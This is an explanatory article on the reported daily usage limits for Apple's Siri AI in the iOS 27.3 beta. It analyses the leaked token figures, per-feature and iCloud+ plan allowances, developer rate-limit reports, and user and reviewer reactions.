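Apple's November rules gave the higher limits as multiples of a "standard device limit" but didn't state that limit. On 27 November, eleven days after the rules, pdfu reported that the second beta of iOS 27.3 gave each device 20 tokens a day for Siri AI. By 1 December an earlier figure of 320 was also available for comparison, and news sites began to report a cut of 93% or 94%.

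### How the numbers emerged

pdfu published the 20-token figure in a post on X. Levytam (2026), in *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3*, and Chawake (2026), in *Siri AI usage limits reportedly start at 20 tokens a day*, reported it the same day. TecStudio's *iOS 27.3 terá limite diário para recursos avançados de inteligência artificial* (2026) added pdfu's limits for other features, and Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026) followed a day later. At this stage the news was that Apple's "generous" limit looked small. Neither TecStudio nor Gizchina mentioned that an earlier version had allowed more.

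On 1 December, AppleInsider's *Siri AI limits are severely cut for iPhone users without iCloud+* (2026) reported a cut "across the board", even for people who pay for iCloud+, with a 93% drop for some users. The next day, Chawake's *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%* (2026) put the reported change for free users at 320 requests per device to 20. iMore attributed the same comparison to a recap on pdfu's website and noted that Apple had not verified it. AppleInsider stated the cut as fact in its summary, while Chawake wrote "could" and "reportedly".

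The coverage relies on pdfu, whom iMore calls a developer and TecStudio and Gizchina call a "leaker". A list of popular stories on the page of MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026) identifies pdfu as a member of the site's forum whose "deep dive" in September pointed to camera features that Apple had not announced. So pdfu has some practice in reading Apple's software, which makes a simple misreading less likely.

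One article may have a second source. *Apple tnie limity dla nowej Siri. Darmowi użytkownicy dostaną marne ochłapy* (Marteklas, 2026), a Polish report of 1 December, credited an unnamed Reddit user who had analyzed system logs in the second beta of macOS 27.3, the Mac version of the same update. That user may well be pdfu, since the new limits match the ones pdfu gave. If it was someone else, two people found the same numbers, but without knowing that, it's safer to count them as one source.

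Gizchina wrote that the figures came from the beta's code, while Marteklas wrote that they came from logs. A log is better evidence that a limit was in force on the tester's device, because it records what the device did or received, whereas a number in code may be a default that Apple's servers override. In either case, Apple could probably change the limit without a software update, because its servers decide how many requests to accept.

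### What a token pays for

In pdfu's account, a token pays for one trip to Private Cloud Compute. Making a picture in Image Playground costs one token, and so does one question to AFM Cloud in Shortcuts. A Siri AI request can cost more. TecStudio relays pdfu's example of a user who asks Siri to find a nearby bookshop that is open now:

1. The request goes to AFM Cloud, which plans how to answer it. This costs one token.
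2. A search tool looks for bookshops. While it does so, Siri opens a session with AFM Cloud Pro, which costs a second token.
3. AFM Cloud Pro receives the search results and writes the answer.

The task has three steps but uses two tokens, apparently because Siri has already opened the Cloud Pro session by the time the search results arrive. A free user could therefore ask about ten such questions a day, though Gizchina expected fewer for tasks with more steps. A user on the 2 TB plan, which has 100 tokens according to pdfu, could ask about fifty.

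The example is also surprising because Cloud Pro is Apple's most demanding model. A bookshop question doesn't sound like complex reasoning, although it does combine the user's location, a search and the current time. If Siri AI uses Cloud Pro for questions like this, they cost Apple more than their simplicity suggests, which would give the company a reason to set a low limit. Free users would also be getting Cloud Pro through Siri, even though they can't choose it in Shortcuts.

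Marteklas also reported that starting a new conversation with Siri in the beta used at least one unit, even if the user sent nothing. She thought this might be a bug. It might also happen because Siri contacts a server as soon as the window opens, so that the model is ready when the user finishes speaking. Someone who opened Siri twenty times without sending anything would use up the allowance.

How much this reduces the ten questions depends on whether the two tokens include the opening unit. If they don't, each bookshop question in a new conversation uses three tokens, so 20 tokens cover six questions. Asking several questions in one conversation would then use fewer tokens than starting a new one each time.

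### Budgets for the other features

pdfu also reported separate daily budgets for the other limited features, and Marteklas gave earlier figures for some of them. The reductions in the last column follow from those numbers.

| Feature | Earlier daily limit per device | Limit in the 27.3 beta | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | 320 | 20 | 93.75% |
| Image Playground and generative photo edits | 120 | 10 | 91.7% |
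| AFM Cloud in Shortcuts | 140 | 5 | 96.4% |
| AFM Cloud Pro in Shortcuts | Not reported | 0 (5 with the 200 GB plan) | Unknown |
| Outside apps that use PCC | Not reported | 5 | Unknown |

The single budget for pictures and photo edits is consistent with the reading that features in one of Apple's categories share a limit. At one token per picture, a user could make ten pictures a day, but only if they edited no photos. TecStudio doesn't report how many tokens a photo edit uses. If an edit also uses one token, a user who needs three attempts to remove a stranger from a photo has enough tokens left for seven pictures.

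The largest reported percentage cut is in Shortcuts, although Siri AI attracted the headlines. Someone who has AFM Cloud summarize each incoming email would get five summaries a day instead of 140. Most people receive five emails before noon, so this would come close to removing the feature for an automation that is supposed to run unattended. Apple's fivefold multiplier for the 2 TB plan would raise the limit to 25.

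AFM Cloud Pro has a budget of zero on free devices, which matches Apple's table. The 200 GB plan adds five tokens. If Apple's multiples for the larger plans start from those five, the 2 TB plan would add 25 tokens, the 6 TB plan 50 and the 12 TB plan 100, but pdfu's reported figures confirm only the five tokens for the 200 GB plan.

Five tokens shared by all outside apps is also very little. A recipe app that sends one request to Apple's server each time the user opens a page would use them up after five pages, leaving none for a translation app on the same phone. Developers may have to rely on the local model or pay for another company's servers.

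### Sixteen regions and a general pool

According to Gizchina, pdfu found these budgets active in 16 regions, including the United States, Canada, Australia, India, Japan and Mexico. In other regions, such as the United Kingdom, devices draw from a general pool in batches.

With separate budgets, making ten pictures leaves the 20 Siri AI tokens untouched. In a general pool, pictures and questions presumably draw on the same allowance, so a user could run out of Siri AI by editing photos, while someone who never makes pictures could use the whole pool for Siri. Gizchina doesn't give the pool's size, so a British user can't tell from pdfu's figures whether they get more or less than an American.

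The UK is also one of the places where Apple does not sell a higher Siri AI limit through iCloud+. This may be because the UK's pool isn't divided by feature, which would make it hard for Apple to multiply the Siri AI limit alone. But Apple's list of exclusions is short, while every country outside pdfu's 16 regions would use the pool. Unless Apple multiplies the whole pool in the countries that use it but aren't excluded, a general pool can't fully explain the exclusions.

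### Where 93% and 94% come from

Both percentages describe the same drop. Going from 320 requests to 20 is a cut of 300, or 93.75%, which leaves one sixteenth of the old limit. AppleInsider apparently dropped the decimals, and Chawake rounded up.

The daily limit fell by 93.75%, but how much a free user loses depends on how many requests they make. Someone who makes 15 server requests on a busy day stays under both limits. Someone who makes 60, enough for about thirty bookshop questions, loses two thirds of their use. Only a person who used all 320 would lose the full 93.75%. At two requests per question, that person would be asking 160 questions a day, or one every six minutes for sixteen hours. Marteklas wrote that the old allowance was more than enough for most people.

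### Did 320 and 20 count the same thing?

The reports use different words for the two numbers. iMore and Chawake wrote "requests" for both. Marteklas called the 320 "requests", in Polish, but the 20 "units", and warned that the new units do not correspond to messages. pdfu used "tokens" in November.

If the earlier figure also counted trips, the number of bookshop questions fell from 160 to 10, a cut of 93.75%, the same as the cut in trips. If it counted whole questions, the number fell from 320 to 10, a cut of 96.9%, and the headline figure understates the change.

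Both figures more likely count trips than questions. If iOS 27 still uses the single-use passes that Dittmar and colleagues described, Apple can count the passes, whereas counting questions would require the phone to track which trips belong together. A tester comparing two versions of the same software would also probably see the same counter in both.

Even if both figures count the same unit, the number of units a question uses may have changed. Siri AI can now access web pages and Health data, so a request that took one trip in the previous version might now take two. But if opening a conversation uses tokens only because of a bug, and Apple fixes it, 20 tokens will cover more questions in the final release than in the beta.

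### Was the earlier limit real?

Apple wrote in September that it would introduce usage limits "in the future", so the previous version could have contained a limit of 320 that Apple didn't enforce. Developers' experience shows that Apple did enforce some limit, but not whether that limit was 320.

In October a developer reported the problem in a post listed on Apple's developer forum page *Posts under Machine Learning & AI topic*. The developer was testing three apps that use PCC and repeatedly hit a limit. Each time, Siri AI and the smart-home features that use PCC also stopped working until the limit reset. The developer found the error "deniedDueToUserDeviceRateLimit" in the log, which suggests that the limit applies to the whole device. The problem began with the public release of iOS 27 and had never occurred during the beta. Apple therefore seems to have enforced a limit from around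 launch day, and it is unclear what it meant by "in the future".

The developer asked how many requests a day were allowed but gave no number. An older thread on the same forum, *What signal should drive fallback for PrivateCloudComputeLanguageModel?*, contains measurements. In August another developer found that 501 requests in one sitting worked, but a total of 786 in a day did not. An Apple staff member replied that they "wouldn't assume a fixed number", because servers often factor in their current load and the length of each request.

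A developer who made 501 requests in one sitting didn't have a limit of 320 a day. The later figure could still be right, because those requests came from an outside app rather than from Siri AI, and iOS 27 was still in testing. Apple may have allowed testers more requests and tightened the limit at launch, which would match the October developer's experience. But the new limit for outside apps, five requests a day, looks severe by comparison. It is about 1% of what that developer used in one sitting, so developers would need a separate allowance just to test their apps.

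A rate limit also differs from a daily quota. Apple's documentation, which the staff member quoted, attributes the rate-limit error to too many requests "in a short window" and advises spacing them out, which would not restore a daily quota. Both limits existed before the 27.3 beta. In another October post, a developer with an iPhone 16e on iOS 27.0.1 asked the server to translate one sentence. The phone showed that the quota was not used up, yet the request failed within 0.14 seconds with a rate-limit error. The phone was in mainland China, where Apple did not offer Siri AI, so the refusal may have had more to do with the region than with the number of requests.

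The reported 320 could therefore have been a daily quota that Apple enforced, one that the phone tracked but Apple didn't enforce, or a setting in the rate limiter. Marteklas wrote that each user could send 320 requests a day in macOS 27.2, but didn't explain how logs from the 27.3 beta revealed the older figure. Few people would have discovered by accident whether the limit was enforced, since they would have had to send 320 requests in a day.

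### Did 320 cover Siri AI alone?

Marteklas listed 320 requests for Siri AI and separate figures for pictures and Shortcuts, which suggests that each feature had its own counter. The October developer's experience suggests otherwise, because requests from three outside apps also shut down Siri AI.

Both can be true if the separate budgets sat under an overall limit for the device. Apple may also have split a shared limit into separate budgets in iOS 27.2, released on 26 October. Or the developer may have been in one of the regions where devices draw from a general pool.

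If there was an overall limit, Siri AI could use at most 320 requests, and fewer if the user relied heavily on other features. People who also made many pictures or used several apps with PCC would then have lost less than the drop from 320 to 20 suggests. Separate budgets would even help them slightly. In the 16 regions, an app that contacts Apple's servers too often could use up the five tokens for outside apps, but it could no longer stop the user from asking Siri a question.

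### What happened to the paid plans

Before the 27.3 beta, paying for more iCloud storage apparently did not raise the request limit. According to Marteklas, each user of macOS 27.2 had 320 requests per device. The October developer bought the largest iCloud plan hoping for a higher limit and noticed no change. The new limits for subscribers should therefore also be compared with 320.

Marteklas reported how many tokens each plan adds for the whole account: 20 with the 200 GB plan, 80 with 2 TB, 180 with 6 TB and 380 with 12 TB. The totals match Apple's published multiples exactly when a device's own 20 tokens are included. This would support the base of 20 if the tester read the added amounts from the logs, but not if the tester calculated them from Apple's table.

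The table below applies these amounts to one device and to a household with three. Marteklas calculated the figures for three devices on the 2 TB plan, and the other rows extend the same calculation.

| Plan | One device (320 before) | Change | Three devices together (960 before) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free or 50 GB | 20 | −93.8% | 60 | −93.8% |
| 200 GB | 40 | −87.5% | 80 | −91.7% |
| 2 TB | 100 | −68.8% | 140 | −85.4% |
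| 6 TB | 200 | −37.5% | 240 | −75.0% |
| 12 TB | 400 | +25.0% | 440 | −54.2% |

AppleInsider's phrase "across the board" is almost right. The only exception is a person with a single device and the 12 TB plan, who could use up to 400 tokens instead of 320. With two or more devices, even that plan allows less than before. Two devices, for example, get 420 tokens in total instead of 640.

Households with many devices lose the most because the allowance for each device fell from 320 requests to 20. The plan's extra tokens don't increase with the number of devices, so the cut approaches 93.75% as a household adds devices, even on an expensive plan.

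The extra access isn't expensive for what it adds, though. A subscriber who used all 80 additional daily tokens of the 2 TB plan for a month would pay about 0.4 cents per token, or less than a cent for a bookshop question, and would also get the storage. Most people won't use all the tokens, so they will pay more per question.

The totals are also maximums. TecStudio reports that iCloud+ tokens reach devices in batches, so one device can hit its limit while another can still make requests. Suppose each batch contains 20 tokens, a size chosen only for illustration. An iPad that has used its own allowance takes a batch from the 2 TB plan for one question and isn't used again that day. If the unused tokens stay on the iPad, up to 19 of the plan's 80 tokens are unavailable to the other devices until the next day.

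## How users and reviewers responded

People argued about whether anyone would notice the reported cut and whether Apple had treated its customers fairly. On Reddit, some users were angry and others said they barely used Siri. A Macworld writer had already reached the limit on a paid plan after a handful of light tasks. Several commentators accepted that Apple would limit server use but criticized it for not stating the exact limits.

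### The discussion on Reddit

On 2 December, iMore covered a discussion in r/apple, Reddit's forum about Apple. Its title presented the cut as a fact, although Apple had not confirmed the figures. iMore found frustration, confusion and indifference in the comments, but did not count how many people held each view and cautioned that the comments were not "a representative survey of Apple users". The indifference is more surprising than the frustration, because people who join a forum about Apple probably care more about its products than most owners do.

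Some users felt they had already paid for Siri AI when they bought their phones. "What are we paying extra for the hardware for at this point?" asked Jamie00003. Another user, wl-hung, called metered limits "so un-Apple". iMore pointed out that these were objections to metering, and that Apple had not added a charge to the hardware. The phone's chip can still run the local models as often as the owner likes. But a buyer can't easily tell which part of Siri AI came with the phone and which part depends on a server that Apple must keep paying for. The limits do have a precedent at Apple, which has long given iCloud users 5 GB of free storage and charged for more, but applying that model to its assistant is new.

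Others thought Siri AI was too unreliable to ration. "At least make your AI actually work," wrote marniman, and several people described slow responses or said they had gone back to the older Siri. iMore noted that nobody had tested these accounts independently. If failed attempts count against the allowance, users get even fewer useful answers. Suppose Siri gets one question in five wrong, and each attempt uses two tokens, as in pdfu's bookshop example. The reported 20 tokens would then allow ten attempts but only about eight useful answers.

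Apple says the limits are meant to ensure a "high-quality, reliable experience for everyone". If answers are slow because the servers are busy, limits could reduce the delays these users describe, but they would not stop the assistant from misunderstanding questions.

Some users were also confused about what Apple was limiting. One, rockinadios, asked why there were limits when requests could run on the device. Apple limits only the features that use its server models, as Apfelpatient, a German site about Apple, had explained in June. The question is still understandable, because the device doesn't show when it contacts a server. Another user, Solkre, hadn't known that a limit existed, which is unsurprising if it was 320 requests a day.

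### How often people use Siri

iMore took its headline from the comment "I'd be mad about this if I used Siri". Other people said they used Siri mainly for timers and alarms, which Apple says will keep working after users reach the limit. The user jugalator doubted that people used Siri often enough to exhaust even the reported allowance.

Older figures support that doubt. In October 2024, Craig Federighi said in an interview that Siri processed about 1.5 billion requests a day. Malik (2024), a technology writer and investor, compared this with an estimated 2.2 billion active Apple devices, or about 0.7 requests per device a day. Use varies widely between people, but even if one device in ten had made all the requests, each would have made only about seven a day. The reported 20 tokens cover around ten bookshop questions, and many of the 2024 requests were presumably simple commands.

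These figures are a weak guide to how people will use Siri AI, because they describe an assistant that couldn't do much. In March 2025, when Apple delayed an earlier plan for a more personal Siri, a writer at TidBITS (2025) described talking to Siri "all the time", but mostly to control lights, set timers, make reminders and play music. The writer doubted that most people would try more advanced features, because Siri had "let them down for too many years". If people come to trust Siri again, they will ask it for more, and iMore suggested that a smarter Siri could make the reported allowances feel much smaller. Siri AI also encourages follow-up questions, and a five-exchange conversation would use half of the 20 tokens if each exchange used as many as the bookshop question.

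People who find Siri AI better may still not use it more. *I spent 48 hours with Siri AI on macOS Golden Gate*, Tom's Guide's review of an early Mac test version, found it "miles ahead of the old Siri". The reviewer would still "probably not" use it regularly, because sending a message or checking email was easy enough without help.

Most owners would probably stay under a limit of 20 requests, at least at first. Those who reached it would tend to be people who used the features Apple advertised most.

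### A Macworld writer reaches the limit

Mahmoud Itani of Macworld provided the most direct evidence that the limit can affect ordinary use. Gizchina reported that he reached it after a handful of fairly light tasks, even though his 2 TB plan is supposed to give up to five times the standard limit. iTouch.hu's *Meglepően szigorú Siri AI napi használati korlátok* (2026), a Hungarian summary of his article, appeared on 19 November, three days after Apple released the second beta. pdfu published the 20-token figure several days later, so Itani was not reacting to it.

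According to iTouch.hu, the tasks included sending a message and asking about the weather. Itani used an Apple TV, an iPhone and other devices, and had a family subscription. After he reached the limit, Siri could no longer carry out more complex tasks.

His experience is hard to reconcile with pdfu's figures for a 2 TB plan. The table shows how many questions each allowance would cover at two tokens per question, as in the bookshop example, or at three, if opening a conversation uses an extra token.

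| Allowance | Tokens | Questions at 2 tokens each | Questions at 3 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device without a larger plan | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| One device with the 2 TB plan | 100 | 50 | 33 |
| Two devices with the 2 TB plan | 120 | 60 | 40 |

A handful of tasks fits the first row far better than the other two. The extra tokens may not have reached the device he was using. TecStudio reported that devices receive them in batches, and the system for distributing them was only days old. Relatives could also have used the shared tokens, but they would have had to make dozens of requests. Or the tasks may have used many more tokens than the bookshop question, perhaps because of a bug.

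It is also unclear whether message and weather requests count toward the limit. Apple gives a simple text message as an example of an everyday request, and both Hackett and Gizchina wrote that such requests don't count. But in the passages they relied on, Apple promises only that everyday requests will still work after the limit is reached. Siri AI might send a simple request to a server while the user has tokens left, and handle it the old way once they run out. Simple requests would then use up the allowance, and if someone sent a few texts in the morning, Siri might be unable to answer a harder question that afternoon.

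However, iTouch.hu may have simplified the list of tasks, since it calls 2 TB the largest iCloud+ plan and then recommends the 6 TB plan a few paragraphs later. A "message" on the list could have been a request like Apple's advanced example, in which Siri has to look up an address and work out when to leave.

A single test like Itani's can show that a paying user is able to reach the limit with light use, but not how common this is. A journalist trying out a new feature probably asks more questions in a day than usual. Van Genabith wrote in December that some beta testers had also reached their limit after a few fairly simple requests. But Itani and these testers were all using test software, and Apple could fix a counting error or raise the allowance before release.

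### Are limits reasonable?

Gizchina criticized Apple but wrote that "charging for heavy use is fair, since servers aren't free". A person who made 320 server requests a day would use as much capacity as sixteen people who made 20 each, if the requests were equally demanding. Without a limit, Apple would have to pay for that use or let the service slow down for everyone.

Viticci was "not surprised" that Apple was following the rest of the AI industry. He joked that people might soon beg John Ternus, who succeeded Cook as Apple's chief executive, to reset their Siri limits, as they already do with Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI. Such limits are common, which shows that other companies face similar costs but not that 20 is a sensible number.

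Viticci found it "a little funny" to worry about limits on models that he considers "quite bad" compared with the leading ones. He argued that people put up with limits on ChatGPT or Claude because those models can do difficult work. The limits are less odd from Apple's side, because even a mediocre answer can be expensive to produce. Siri AI also competes on more than the strength of its models, since it can search a user's messages and act inside apps.

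In a longer assessment for MacStories in the summer, Viticci had accepted that Siri AI was not meant for people who work with the most advanced models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Anyone who expected it to handle such tasks or deep research would be disappointed, as he was at first. If Apple is aiming at casual users, a low limit may suit most of them, but the cost argument for it is weaker because casual users don't put much load on the servers.

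Velasco was more suspicious and wrote that Apple was looking to "cash in" on its AI features. In June, MacRumors' *iCloud+ Is Starting to Look Like Apple's Paid AI Tier* (2026) had already described the new iCloud+ as something like an AI plan with storage included, and as another source of services revenue. Ternus later confirmed the basic plan. On 3 November, Quintet's *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use* (2026) reported that he expected limits on free use of server features, with paid access to follow through iCloud+.

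The reported figures give Velasco's suspicion some support. Many more people might pay to raise a limit of 20 requests than the old limit of 320, which hardly anyone would pay to raise, and the lower limit arrived in the same beta as the paid increases. But the timing would be the same if Apple had found that Siri AI cost more to run than it expected. People who already pay for 200 GB or more also get a higher limit than free users at no extra charge, which a company that wanted only to maximize revenue would not do. Apple could be trying both to reduce its costs and to sell more subscriptions.

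### Restrictions after the purchase

Gizchina objected mainly to how Apple introduced the limits. Apple had used Siri AI to promote its new software, and people now needed a larger iCloud plan to get what Gizchina called "the full version".

That description is slightly exaggerated, because free users keep all of Siri AI's features but can't use them as often. The difference may not matter much to someone who uses up the free allowance by lunchtime, though, and Itani's test suggests that upgrading might not solve the problem either.

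Whether Apple changed the terms after people had paid depends on when they bought their devices. Someone who bought an iPhone after 9 September could have known that Siri AI would have a daily limit, because Apple disclosed it five days before releasing iOS 27. MacRumors reported the limit the same day, under a headline that called it Apple's "fine print". Someone who bought an iPhone 16 in 2024 because Apple was promoting a more capable Siri had no such warning, and waited two years for the new assistant before learning of the limit.

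Even buyers who read the fine print knew only that there would be a limit. If pdfu's figures are right, the allowance in the first weeks was so large that most people would never have noticed it, and they could reasonably have expected something similar to continue. Apple's right to change the limits at any time protects it legally, but doesn't make a 94% cut easier to foresee.

Apple had faced a similar complaint earlier in the year over Creator Studio, a bundle of creative apps that includes Final Cut Pro and Logic Pro. Apple advertised the bundle with "unlimited possibilities", but AppleInsider reported in February that the apps' AI features had limits that Apple mentioned only on a support page. The developer Steve Troughton-Smith reached those limits far sooner than he had expected. Apple did mention limits in its first press release for Siri AI.

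### "Generous", without a number

Apple calls the free allowance "generous" but doesn't say how large it is. Hackett wrote, "What are those limits? Who knows!" He compared Apple's table to a "Bezos chart", a chart that shows growth without any figures, named after Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. AppleInsider called the free amount "quite vague", and Gizchina criticized the company for "hiding the numbers".

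Apple's best defense for not publishing a figure is that the allowance may vary, so a number could mislead people, especially if it counted server requests, which users can't see. Someone who read "20 a day" would expect 20 answers but might get 10.

Apple is asking people to pay for multiples of an unknown standard limit. If that limit is 20 tokens, the 200 GB plan gives a single device up to 40, or about twenty bookshop questions a day. If it is still 320, the plan gives up to 640, which almost nobody needs. Apple's table would look the same in both cases, so customers can't use it to judge whether the plan is worth buying. They could decide if Apple gave even a rough number of typical questions for each plan.

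"Generous" might be accurate for most people, since ten questions is a lot by the standards of 2024, when the average device made fewer than one Siri request a day. It evidently was not accurate for Itani, who reached his limit on a plan that costs $9.99 a month.

### Comparing Siri AI with other assistants

The reported allowance of 20 Siri AI tokens is not directly comparable with OpenAI's and Google's limits on free use of ChatGPT and the Gemini app, because chatbot limits are often stated in messages or prompts. Asking a chatbot for a bookshop that is open now counts as one message, however many searches the chatbot makes before it answers. In pdfu's account, the same question to Siri AI uses two tokens, so 20 tokens would cover ten such questions, or fewer requests that take more steps.

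When users reach a chatbot's limit, it might restore access after a few hours or switch to a smaller model so the conversation can continue, whereas Siri AI pauses advanced requests until around midnight. Chatbot limits also usually apply to an account rather than to each device.

Users who run out of Siri AI can still take many questions to ChatGPT or Gemini, which can explain an eclipse or suggest drinks for a potluck. They could save Siri AI for requests that depend on what is on their phone, such as finding out who is bringing the salad, because a separate chatbot app can't simply search an iPhone's text messages.
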